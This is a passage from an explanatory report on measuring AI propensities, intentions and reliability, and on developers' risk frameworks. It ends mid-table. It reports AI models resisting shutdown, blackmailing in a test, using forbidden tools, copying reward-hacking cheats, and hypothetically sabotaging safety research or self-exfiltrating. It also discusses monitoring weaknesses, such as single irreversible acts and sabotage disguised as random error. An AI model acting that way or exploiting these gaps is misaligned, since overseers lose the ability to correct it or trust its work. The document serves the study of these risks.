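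Tendencies also helped slightly to predict which questions a model would get right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on ratings of 18 abilities that each question required, then added ratings of the relevant tendencies. They scored the predictor by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They began with 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so that a model inclined to answer anyway would do badly. For models told to have no such inclination, the predictor's average score rose from 0.673 to 0.693.

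A harder test used six existing sets of questions that were not designed to reveal these tendencies, including the American SAT and LSAT exams. When the predictor was trained on five sets and tested on the sixth, adding information about tendencies improved its score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. A gain this consistent would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. When the predictor was trained on other questions from the same sets it was tested on, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

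A gain of 0.019 means that the predictor correctly orders about two more pairs of questions in every hundred. That is a small improvement, but tendencies have few chances to affect exam results. The researchers expect larger effects when agents work on long tasks or deal with other people, but they have not yet tested this. For now, their results show that tendencies provide some information that abilities don't. PropensityBench gives a better idea of how large the differences can be.

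In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method from 4 tendencies to 28, with 8,376 questions. Some of the additions, such as the need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, are obviously connected to safety. The guide for cooperativeness describes an AI anaesthetist that must decide whether to send a patient's heart rate to an AI surgeon. Only an agent with a very strong aversion to cooperating would withhold the heart rate and let the patient die.

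This battery gives researchers a common scale, but it does not yet include a measurement of any AI system. So far its creators have checked only whether the questions are consistent. One language model wrote each question for a particular band, and another tried to identify the band without being shown it. The second model found the exact band 30.5% of the time and came within one level at both ends 83.2% of the time. For psychopathy, it was exactly right on only 6.2% of questions. An error of one level can matter a good deal, since in the car example a one-level difference lowered the chance of success from 90% to 54%. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that no independent source gives the correct bands, so the battery can be shown to be useful only if its scores predict behaviour.

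### From tendency to intention

Even a perfect measurement of a tendency wouldn't explain it, and an explanation can help predict what a system will do in new conditions. Researchers trained one agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another on levels with coins in many places. On the first set of levels both agents would reach the coin, so their records would look alike. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the first agent ignored it and kept going to the end of the level, while the second picked it up. Developers who knew that the first agent had learned to aim for the end of the level could have predicted what it would do when the coin moved.

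Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this example to illustrate a functional definition of intention. Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting. This is the case if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed whatever the agent did.

Suppose the hospital agent that clears backups when disk space runs short gains 10 points for free space and loses 1 point for the work of deleting. Deleting the backups gives it 9 points and doing nothing gives it 0. If the hospital installs a bigger disk, so that free space is guaranteed, doing nothing gives it 10. That is at least as good as the 9 it got from deleting, so the agent intended to free up space. If instead a fault is certain to make the backups unreadable without freeing any space, doing nothing still gives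 it 0, so the agent did not intend to destroy the backups. An agent that wanted to destroy evidence would keep deleting after the bigger disk arrived, but would stop if the backups were already unreadable.

The full definition also covers an agent with several reasons, none sufficient alone. The intended outcomes are the smallest set that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good. The definition depends on the agent's beliefs, so an agent can't intend an effect it doesn't foresee.

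Nobody can directly observe how many points a real model assigns to free disk space, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test. A tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help, but recommended the aspirin when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. Because its advice changed once help was guaranteed, GPT-4 had, by this test, intended the user to get help.

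The test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once it saw the name. The test can't distinguish these explanations. It is most trustworthy for an agent that always finds the best way to pursue its aims, however its situation changes, and the researchers admit that it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

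### Do researchers read human motives into models?

Some researchers think the field already talks about intentions too freely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which looked like the invention of a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim's signs. According to Summerfield and colleagues, scheming research has some of the same faults, including a reliance on striking anecdotes, too few comparison conditions and language that assumes the subject has a mind.

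In one of their examples, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and then, partway through, to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. Because their instructions conflicted, this is weaker evidence of a wish to survive than it may seem. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed.

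Some supporters of this view also compare a language model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly on stage doesn't reveal a desire to hurt people or predict how the actor will behave at home. In many studies, researchers ask a model to play an employee in a made-up company and then treat its choices as evidence of what the model wants.

These are fair criticisms of many studies, but they apply more to how people interpret tendencies than to measuring them. PropensityBench reports rates over thousands of tests, and compares results with and without pressure, and with alarming and harmless names. Critics can still object that its scenarios are contrived. Summerfield and colleagues make that objection to a study in which models blackmailed an employee after the researchers had closed off other ways to reach the goal.

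They also accept that a functional approach to intention may be reasonable, and the definition from Ward and colleagues could help with their own example. A tester could tell the model that another system will finish the maths problems after the shutdown. If the model then stops overwriting the command, it was probably trying to get the problems solved. If it still overwrites the command, its developers have more reason to worry.

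An agent playing a ruthless employee differs from an actor playing a gangster because the agent may have working passwords, while the actor's gun is fake. The agent could do real damage even if it had no lasting desires. As with an actor, though, one performance is little guide to the next, which is a good reason to test a model in many roles and to treat the new battery with care. Romero and colleagues themselves warn that human terms can suggest misleading causes. A high psychopathy score would summarise a model's answers to a set of questions and would not be a diagnosis.

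### Harm without malice

The best-known argument for expecting harm from advanced AI doesn't assume hostile motives. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later developed it. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more money, computing power and freedom to act. It therefore has a reason to seek these things even if nobody gave it a desire for them. Writers on AI safety call these things instrumental goals, because the system pursues them as means to something else.

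Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose that the robot gets 1 point for fetching the coffee, that there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first, and that it loses 0.05 points if it disables the switch. Its expected score is 0.8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. The person who might switch it off enters the calculation only as a 20% chance of failure, and the calculation would be the same if the robot were looking for a cure for cancer.

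This gets worse as systems become more capable, because they can find more ways to stay on and get what they need. A system might copy itself to another computer or take money from an account that nobody is watching. Anyone who depended on the money would suffer, even though harming them was not the system's goal.

Ward and colleagues also discuss the coffee robot. By their definition, it intends to resist being switched off, because it wouldn't resist if its continued operation were guaranteed. It doesn't intend to harm the person at the switch, so an agent can intend to escape human control without intending to hurt anyone.

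The argument depends on what the goal leaves out, because the robot would leave the switch alone if doing so were worth more than 0.15 points to it. Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want, so that a machine treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong. The argument is also weaker for acquiring resources than for survival when the task is small, since a robot fetching one cup of coffee gains nothing from owning a coffee plantation.

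It is less clear how far the argument applies to today's models. As Summerfield and colleagues note, part of the theoretical case rests on an average over all possible goals, and developers don't choose goals at random. Training may produce systems that take more than the task into account, but it may also produce systems that focus only on the task, since developers often reward a system for finishing. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that current models do nothing until somebody prompts them. That is less reassuring for agents, which can work for many hours after a single prompt, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

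PropensityBench shows a modest version of the same problem. Sehwag and colleagues assume that their agents want only to complete the task, and they attribute misuse to bad reasoning about how to do so, "not malice". When the agents explained why they had used a forbidden tool, they most often wrote that the task required it. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, but they fit the results. The misuse is still misalignment rather than an honest mistake, because the agents knew the rule they were breaking.

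Testing only for ill will would miss most of this. Suppose an assessor asks an agent about its attitude to people, then searches its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting or answering) for hostility. Many of the agents in PropensityBench would probably pass, because they would agree that the forbidden tool was off limits and their reasoning would be about deadlines.

Looking for intended harm is not enough either. Ward and colleagues describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. By their definition he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The law's broader notion of indirect intent covers side effects a person is almost certain to cause. An assessor should use the broader notion too, since the neighbour loses the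 car whether or not the man intended it.

A more useful test sets up a situation where a limit gets in the way of the agent's task and checks whether the agent still respects it. The hospital could run a copy of its well-behaved agent on made-up records, fill the disk and see whether the agent deletes the backups. The agent might behave well only because it recognised the test, or it might break the limit under some pressure that the test didn't include. But the hospital would then have some evidence about why the backups had survived.

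## The view that reliability and predictability should count

Suppose the hospital's agent passes this test by leaving the backups alone when the disk is full, whatever pressure the testers add. A month later, it could still misread a date, mistake this week's backup for last year's, and erase it. People who put reliability and predictability first worry mainly about failures like this, and argue that neither greater ability nor better aims will eliminate them.

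Better aims don't prevent mistakes by an agent that is already trying to do the right thing. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives some evidence of this. Anthropic found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, but in internal tests it sometimes got dates wrong, ignored available tools and deleted files by accident. This often happened in coding, where Anthropic had worked hard to improve the model's performance.

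Greater ability usually reduces errors, but people respond by giving agents longer jobs and checking their work less. An agent that makes a serious mistake on one step in 1,000 has a 98% chance of completing a 20-step job without one, but only a 37% chance for a 1,000-step job. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better, unless it makes one that nobody can undo.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does on its own. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may still be useful to someone who checks its work, but it isn't fit to work unsupervised.

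### Reliability without predictability, and the reverse

Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices to process, 500 of them in foreign currencies. One agent gets every foreign invoice wrong and every other invoice right. A second agent gets only 10 invoices wrong, but those 10 have nothing in common, and the agent is as confident about them as about the rest.

The agent that fails on foreign invoices is much less reliable and makes 50 times as many errors. But its errors are completely predictable, so the company can give the 500 foreign invoices to a person and end up with no mistakes. To get the same result from the more reliable agent, someone would have to check all 10,000 invoices.

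Rabanser and colleagues prefer predictable failures to rarer, unexpected ones. Whether that is better depends on what a failure costs. If each error costs $20 to correct, the company should accept the 10 mistakes to avoid processing 500 invoices by hand. If a single error could send $2 million to the wrong account, the company should probably prefer the agent whose failures are predictable.

### Measuring reliability

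Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability with twelve metrics in four groups, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency concerns what happens when an agent repeats a task under the same conditions. The metrics compare whether it succeeds, which kinds of action it takes, in what order, and how much time and money it uses. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for outcomes is

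consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds on four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because it always gets the same result.

Robustness measures how well an agent maintains its success rate when conditions change. The researchers reword the instructions, make tools fail, or change the format of the data, and then divide the agent's new success rate by its old one. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75.

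To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. They use three metrics. Calibration, described in an earlier section, is how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is how often the agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score combines the two. The researchers leave the safety score, described earlier, out of their overall score because an average could hide a catastrophe that happens 1% of the time.

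The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require agents to search the web, use files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions.

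Their main conclusion is that reliability lagged behind accuracy. Over 24 months of releases it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Comparing the least and most accurate agents in the tracker gives a better idea of what changed:

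| Score | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability (average of the three scores above) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The overall score couldn't have risen as steeply as accuracy, since robustness was already close to its maximum. Most of the increase came from predictability, and much of that may reflect higher accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always claims to be certain gets a Brier score of 0.80, almost as high as the most accurate agent's.

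The discrimination scores are more worrying. The most accurate agent was right nearly five times as often as the least accurate one, but its confidence was little better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. It resembles the second invoice agent, which seldom fails and gives no warning when it does. The best discrimination score among the agents was 0.75.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents handled tool failures well but sometimes did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

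These results are limited because the researchers tested each set of tasks with only one kind of agent software and relied on another language model to judge safety. They also used only five attempts. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt should score 0 for consistency, but over five attempts it would average 0.2, so the published scores probably overstate the consistency of inconsistent agents. The study also doesn't include the later Astra models.

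A more basic objection is that reliability will follow from accuracy, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks. Until one is, two agents with the same accuracy can differ a good deal in consistency. If an agent fails on the same 40% of tasks every time, engineers can look for the fault, but they have much less evidence to work from if it has a 40% chance of failing at any task.

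The researchers also believe that tests like theirs could have given warning of the incidents they list. Replit could have reworded the instruction not to delete the database and checked whether its assistant still followed it. The researchers are judging with hindsight and did not test the assistant themselves, but the check would have taken little effort.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

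Whether an agent fails the same way each time may also be a clue to why it fails. An agent that pursues a wrong goal should repeatedly err in the same direction, while one that loses track of its task should err in many directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask which kind of failure to expect from more capable systems.

They borrowed a standard method from statistics, which divides error into bias and variance. Suppose that the right dose of a drug is 100 mg. An agent that always recommends 110 mg is biased, because its average answer is wrong by 10. Another recommends 90 mg half the time and 110 mg the other half. Its average answer is correct, so its error is all variance. If errors are squared, the two parts add up:

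error = bias² + variance

Both agents have an error of 100. For the agent that always says 110 mg it consists of a bias² of 100 and a variance of 0, and for the other agent it is the reverse. The researchers then calculate

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is 0 for the agent that always recommends 110 mg and 1 for the one that alternates. A third agent that alternated between 100 mg and 120 mg would have a bias² of 100 and a variance of 100, so its error-incoherence would be 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use a version of the calculation that compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

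The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in attempts longer than the median than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

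On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

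Averaging several answers reduced variance, as the theory predicts. With four answers, variance falls to a quarter, while bias stays the same. Averaging would help the agent that alternates between 90 mg and 110 mg, but actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But they worry that when developers have rewarded a system for the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models become more capable.

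Critics objected to this conclusion soon after the paper came out. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a writer using the name RobertM pointed out that error-incoherence is only a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can score very high if its few errors are inconsistent. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is ineffective. RobertM also argued that the small models in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked skill, and that this tells us little about models with bad aims. A reply on behalf of the research team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated the implications. In their revised summary, the researchers call the relationship with model size "inconsistent" and treat the finding about length as their most robust.

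*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges that finding too, on the grounds that a short argument may be able to justify fewer of a question's possible answers than a long one. If so, longer attempts would vary more regardless of the model, and the result would reflect the questions rather than the models. This is plausible for multiple choice but less clearly so for coding, where the same pattern appeared.

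The measure also can't rule out bad aims. An agent could deliberately plant a bug in one run out of ten, causing a test to fail, and otherwise do perfect work. If a failed test counts as 1 and a passed test as 0, the average is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01, variance is 0.09 and the total error is 0.10. Error-incoherence is then 0.9, close to the maximum, although the agent intended every failure. On any pass-or-fail test scored this way, error-incoherence equals 1 minus the failure rate, so rare sabotage gets the same score as equally rare accidents. The study is good evidence that long tasks produce inconsistent errors, but it can't show that the errors are unintended.

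### Failing together

The expected number of failures also gives little information about how they will be spread. Suppose that a thousand hospitals each use a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of losing its hospital's records on a given day. The expected number of losses that day is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

If the copies fail independently, there is a 37% chance that no hospital loses its records that day, and ten or more losses would happen about once in ten million days. If the copies instead fail only when something affects all of them, such as a faulty update, the expected number of losses is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of a thousand at once.

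A thousand simultaneous losses usually do more than a thousand times the damage of one, because people cope with a local failure by relying on places that haven't failed. The expected harm is therefore usually greater if the copies fail together than if they fail separately. Suppose one loss costs $1 million because the hospital can send its patients elsewhere, while a thousand losses at once cost $10 billion because there is nowhere to send them. The expected cost is $1 million a day if the copies fail separately and 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million a day if they fail together.

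Ordinary testing may not reveal the difference. A tester could watch one copy for years and measure its failure rate perfectly without learning whether the other copies would have failed on the same days.

Consistency can make failures worse when many copies of an agent are in use. If an agent always miscalculates ages on 29 February, every copy will do so on the same morning, whereas random errors would be spread over the year. A hospital that buys one copy is better off with the consistent agent, because it can find the fault and work around it, but a health ministry that buys a thousand has to worry about consistent faults that nobody has found yet.

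### Agents that copy one another

Agents can also fail together because they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass it.

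When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams with a shared record of past work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody had retrained the model, and the instructions still forbade cheating.

A small change in the instructions could be enough to start the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 after Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

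Rejecting the cheats had a limited effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, while other agents learn how to cheat from the code itself. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

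Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. Over three rounds, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But in another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not.

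One accepted cheat affected the models very differently. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they don't measure how often cheating would start and spread in real work.

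They do show that a propensity measured on a single agent can be badly wrong for a team. Someone who tested the main model alone would have expected 7 cheats in 100 jobs, but a company whose record contained an accepted cheat could have got 94. But the change is fairly regular, so a company that tests its agents in teams has a good chance of foreseeing it.

### When unreliability is reassuring

Unreliability can be dangerous, but it can also protect people from an agent with bad aims. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) considered whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It thought this very unlikely, and one of its three main reasons was that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. The model made simple arithmetic errors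 and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.

An agent that is unreliable on long tasks would also be unreliable at carrying out a long plot, so if it had bad aims, it would probably give itself away before it succeeded. If a plan has 50 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each one without an error that exposes it, its chance of completing all 50 is about 8%. Anthropic added that it would need to catch only a handful of clear attempts before it withdrew the model, changed it or monitored it much more closely.

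The same reasoning is not very reassuring about a harmful act that takes only one step, which our agent would complete 95% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a model that already has access to confidential documents could leak them online without much skill or planning. The company considered its monitoring only a weak protection against this. Of the nine routes to harm it examined, it was least able to rule out this one, though this was also the furthest from directly causing a catastrophe. In a small test with 11 scenarios and 10 runs of each, Opus 4 never leaked. But if the runs were independent, a model that leaked 2% of the time would still have about a one in nine chance of never leaking in the test.

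Anthropic also considered the possibility that a model would deliberately do poor work on safety research by writing buggy code or pursuing unpromising ideas. This would be easy to do, and if the model often made mistakes anyway, a few deliberate ones would be hard to notice. Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that the model had no such aim.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was pretending to be unreliable. The company had trained it hard to be more reliable, and earlier models had shown similar weaknesses. The model's mistakes also limited how widely the company used it, which would not help a model trying to gain influence.

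This kind of reassurance disappears as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. It called the remaining errors "indirect but non-negligible evidence" that the model could not keep a hidden goal secret through so many tests. The report also listed innocent mistakes in important work among the possible causes of catastrophe, so it treated errors as both reassurance and a risk. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy later that year were also long tasks, and every one succeeded.

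Suppose developers raise an agent's success rate on each step of a task from 95% to 99.9%, so that it makes one-fiftieth as many mistakes. This is a great improvement for a hospital that uses the agent if its aims are good, but if they are bad, its chance of completing a harmful 50-step plan rises from 8% to 95%.

### Predictable harm

One objection to this view is that a system can be predictably harmful. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do well on their consistency, robustness and calibration metrics and still pursue goals its users would reject. PropensityBench offers a possible example. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a forbidden tool in 79% of tests, so a prediction that it would do so in a given test would usually have been right.

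Supporters can reply that expected harm is easier to deal with. If an agent always clears the backups when the disk fills up, the hospital can install a bigger disk or take away the agent's access. A consistent fault is also easier to find. One test with a full disk would reveal this one, but testers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears at random once in 10,000 tasks.

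This reply is good only when the people who foresee the harm can prevent it and have a reason to, which is often not the case. An employer may know that its staffing system always favours one group of workers and keep using it because the harm falls on other people. Criminals benefit from predictability too. If a particular trick gets past a model's safeguards every time, an attacker can build a business on it. And once a model is helping with an attack, the victims would be better off if it were unreliable.

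Consistency also helps testers only if they create the conditions in which the fault appears. An agent that clears backups whenever the disk is full would pass 30,000 tests if the disk had space in all of them. An agent that behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and badly otherwise, would be just as consistent. Someone who knew this rule could always predict the agent's behaviour, but the hospital could not tell from the test record that the rule existed.

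## How risk frameworks weigh the factors

A hospital with one AI agent can judge each incident as it happens, but a company that releases several models a year usually writes its rules in advance. These rules form its risk framework.

Most frameworks use capability to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They differ over what can then lower the estimate of the model's risk, and some leave out harm the model might cause by mistake. Anthropic publishes enough of its reasoning to show how much these choices affect the estimate.

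### The trigger in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

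The weapons thresholds depend on capability alone. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that might kill on a catastrophic scale.

The misalignment threshold also depends on how people use the system. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that is moderately able to act on its own and deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. An agent that is below the threshold while drafting letters could therefore cross it once it runs a company's servers.

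This trigger depends on whether the system could commit the sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", regardless of its propensity to do so. "Inadvertently" describes how the system comes to have the goal, so the trigger covers cases where a developer accidentally trains a model towards sabotage. It is much less clear that it covers accidents such as a model destroying something because it misread a file name.

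Propensity matters once a model has crossed the threshold, when the developer should make a strong argument that the model won't commit such sabotage. Anthropic says this argument can at first rely heavily on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of restricted access, monitoring, tests of whether the model can do lasting damage unnoticed, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

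This standard is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee it. For its own models, the company plans to describe capabilities, propensities and monitoring in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Crossing the misalignment threshold therefore leads to a written argument rather than a fixed list of safeguards, so the quality of that argument matters a great deal.

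A company can also rewrite its thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had recently narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to cover only AI that can substitute for scarce human experts. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but below the threshold. If he is right, the written thresholds matter less than the judgment of the people applying them.

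### Attempt and success

For a model to cause harm, it has to attempt a harmful act and the act has to succeed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, assesses these two steps separately. They correspond to the first two terms of the expected-harm formula at the start. The third term, damage, mainly affects which acts Anthropic prioritizes. These are acts that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of major harm from future AI, such as a rise of 50% or more in the chance of a global catastrophe (for example, from 2% to at least 3%).

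To assess whether the model would attempt these acts, Anthropic drew on experience with earlier models, checks of the training process, and tests of the finished model's behaviour. Much of the argument is by elimination. If the model had an undiscovered tendency towards one of these acts, either it hid the tendency or the tests never triggered it. Anthropic thought the first unlikely because the model didn't seem able to hide a tendency across so many tests. It could not rule out the second, but its evidence included records of real work inside the company, which probably contained opportunities for every act on its list. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of them.

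The assessment of success depends heavily on monitoring, most of which takes place after the model has acted. This works well against plans that require many harmful acts. If a monitor detects only 10% of harmful acts and a plan requires 20 of them, there is an 88% chance that it detects at least one, and the company can then search for the rest. If one act is enough to do permanent damage, the chance of detection is only 10%, and the warning comes too late anyway. Anthropic accepts that this kind of monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible acts.

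The company then applies both assessments to six "pathways" to harm:

- doing poor work on safety research across many tasks
- undermining a few important pieces of safety research
- hiding security flaws in code for future models to use
- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself to outside computers and running there
- running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company

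Anthropic's reports of February and August 2026 add two more, on other AI developers and governments. The April update left out harm through outside use because only a few customers had access to Mythos Preview. Restricting access reduced the assessed risk without any change to the model.

For each pathway, Anthropic lists reasons to expect no major harm and grades them. Of the 21 reasons, 11 are "moderate" and 10 are "weak". One reason, that the model probably lacks the propensity, appears under every pathway and is usually moderate. It is weak only for the unmonitored copy, because the model might start one just to get around a limit on its permissions, which would be dangerous even without a harmful motive. Anthropic is more confident that the model wouldn't go on to use the copy for harm.

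Another reason is that people don't fully trust the model's work. Employees check its important results for ordinary errors, and the same checks would catch many deliberate ones. Anthropic thought that if the model selectively did poor work on a project that was someone's main priority, it was unlikely to cause a fundamentally wrong conclusion or to more than quadruple the time needed to get an experiment right. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

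Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Three independent safeguards that each stop 70% of attempts would let through only 2.7%. But some of Anthropic's reasons share evidence. It uses tests of the model's ability to act covertly to judge both whether the model has bad aims and whether monitoring would work. If those tests underestimated that ability, the case for both judgments would be weaker than it appears.

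The update rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", largely because the model was more capable.

### The formula of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the case more formally, in eight numbered claims. It focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release Model 2. An unreleased model can still cause harm because employees use it on the company's own systems.

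The report defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", meaning a particular piece of the model's internal processing in a given context. According to Mowshowitz, who reproduces the definition, a computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should act.

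Under this definition, a model that schemes while producing a harmless-looking answer is misaligned, even if no existing tool could detect the scheming. The definition is sensible, but it leaves assessors to estimate something they often can't observe.

Mowshowitz likes the definition but would change two things. He would have it refer to any developer's statement of intended behaviour, so that others could use the definition too. He would also have it require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified after reflection, because breaking a rule is sometimes the right choice. For example, an agent that ignores an instruction in order to call an ambulance may not be misaligned.

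The report then estimates risk as a product:

expected harm = probability of misalignment × harm expected if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

It does this for three kinds of misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists. The others are unknown and severe. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026) collects the ratings:

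| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
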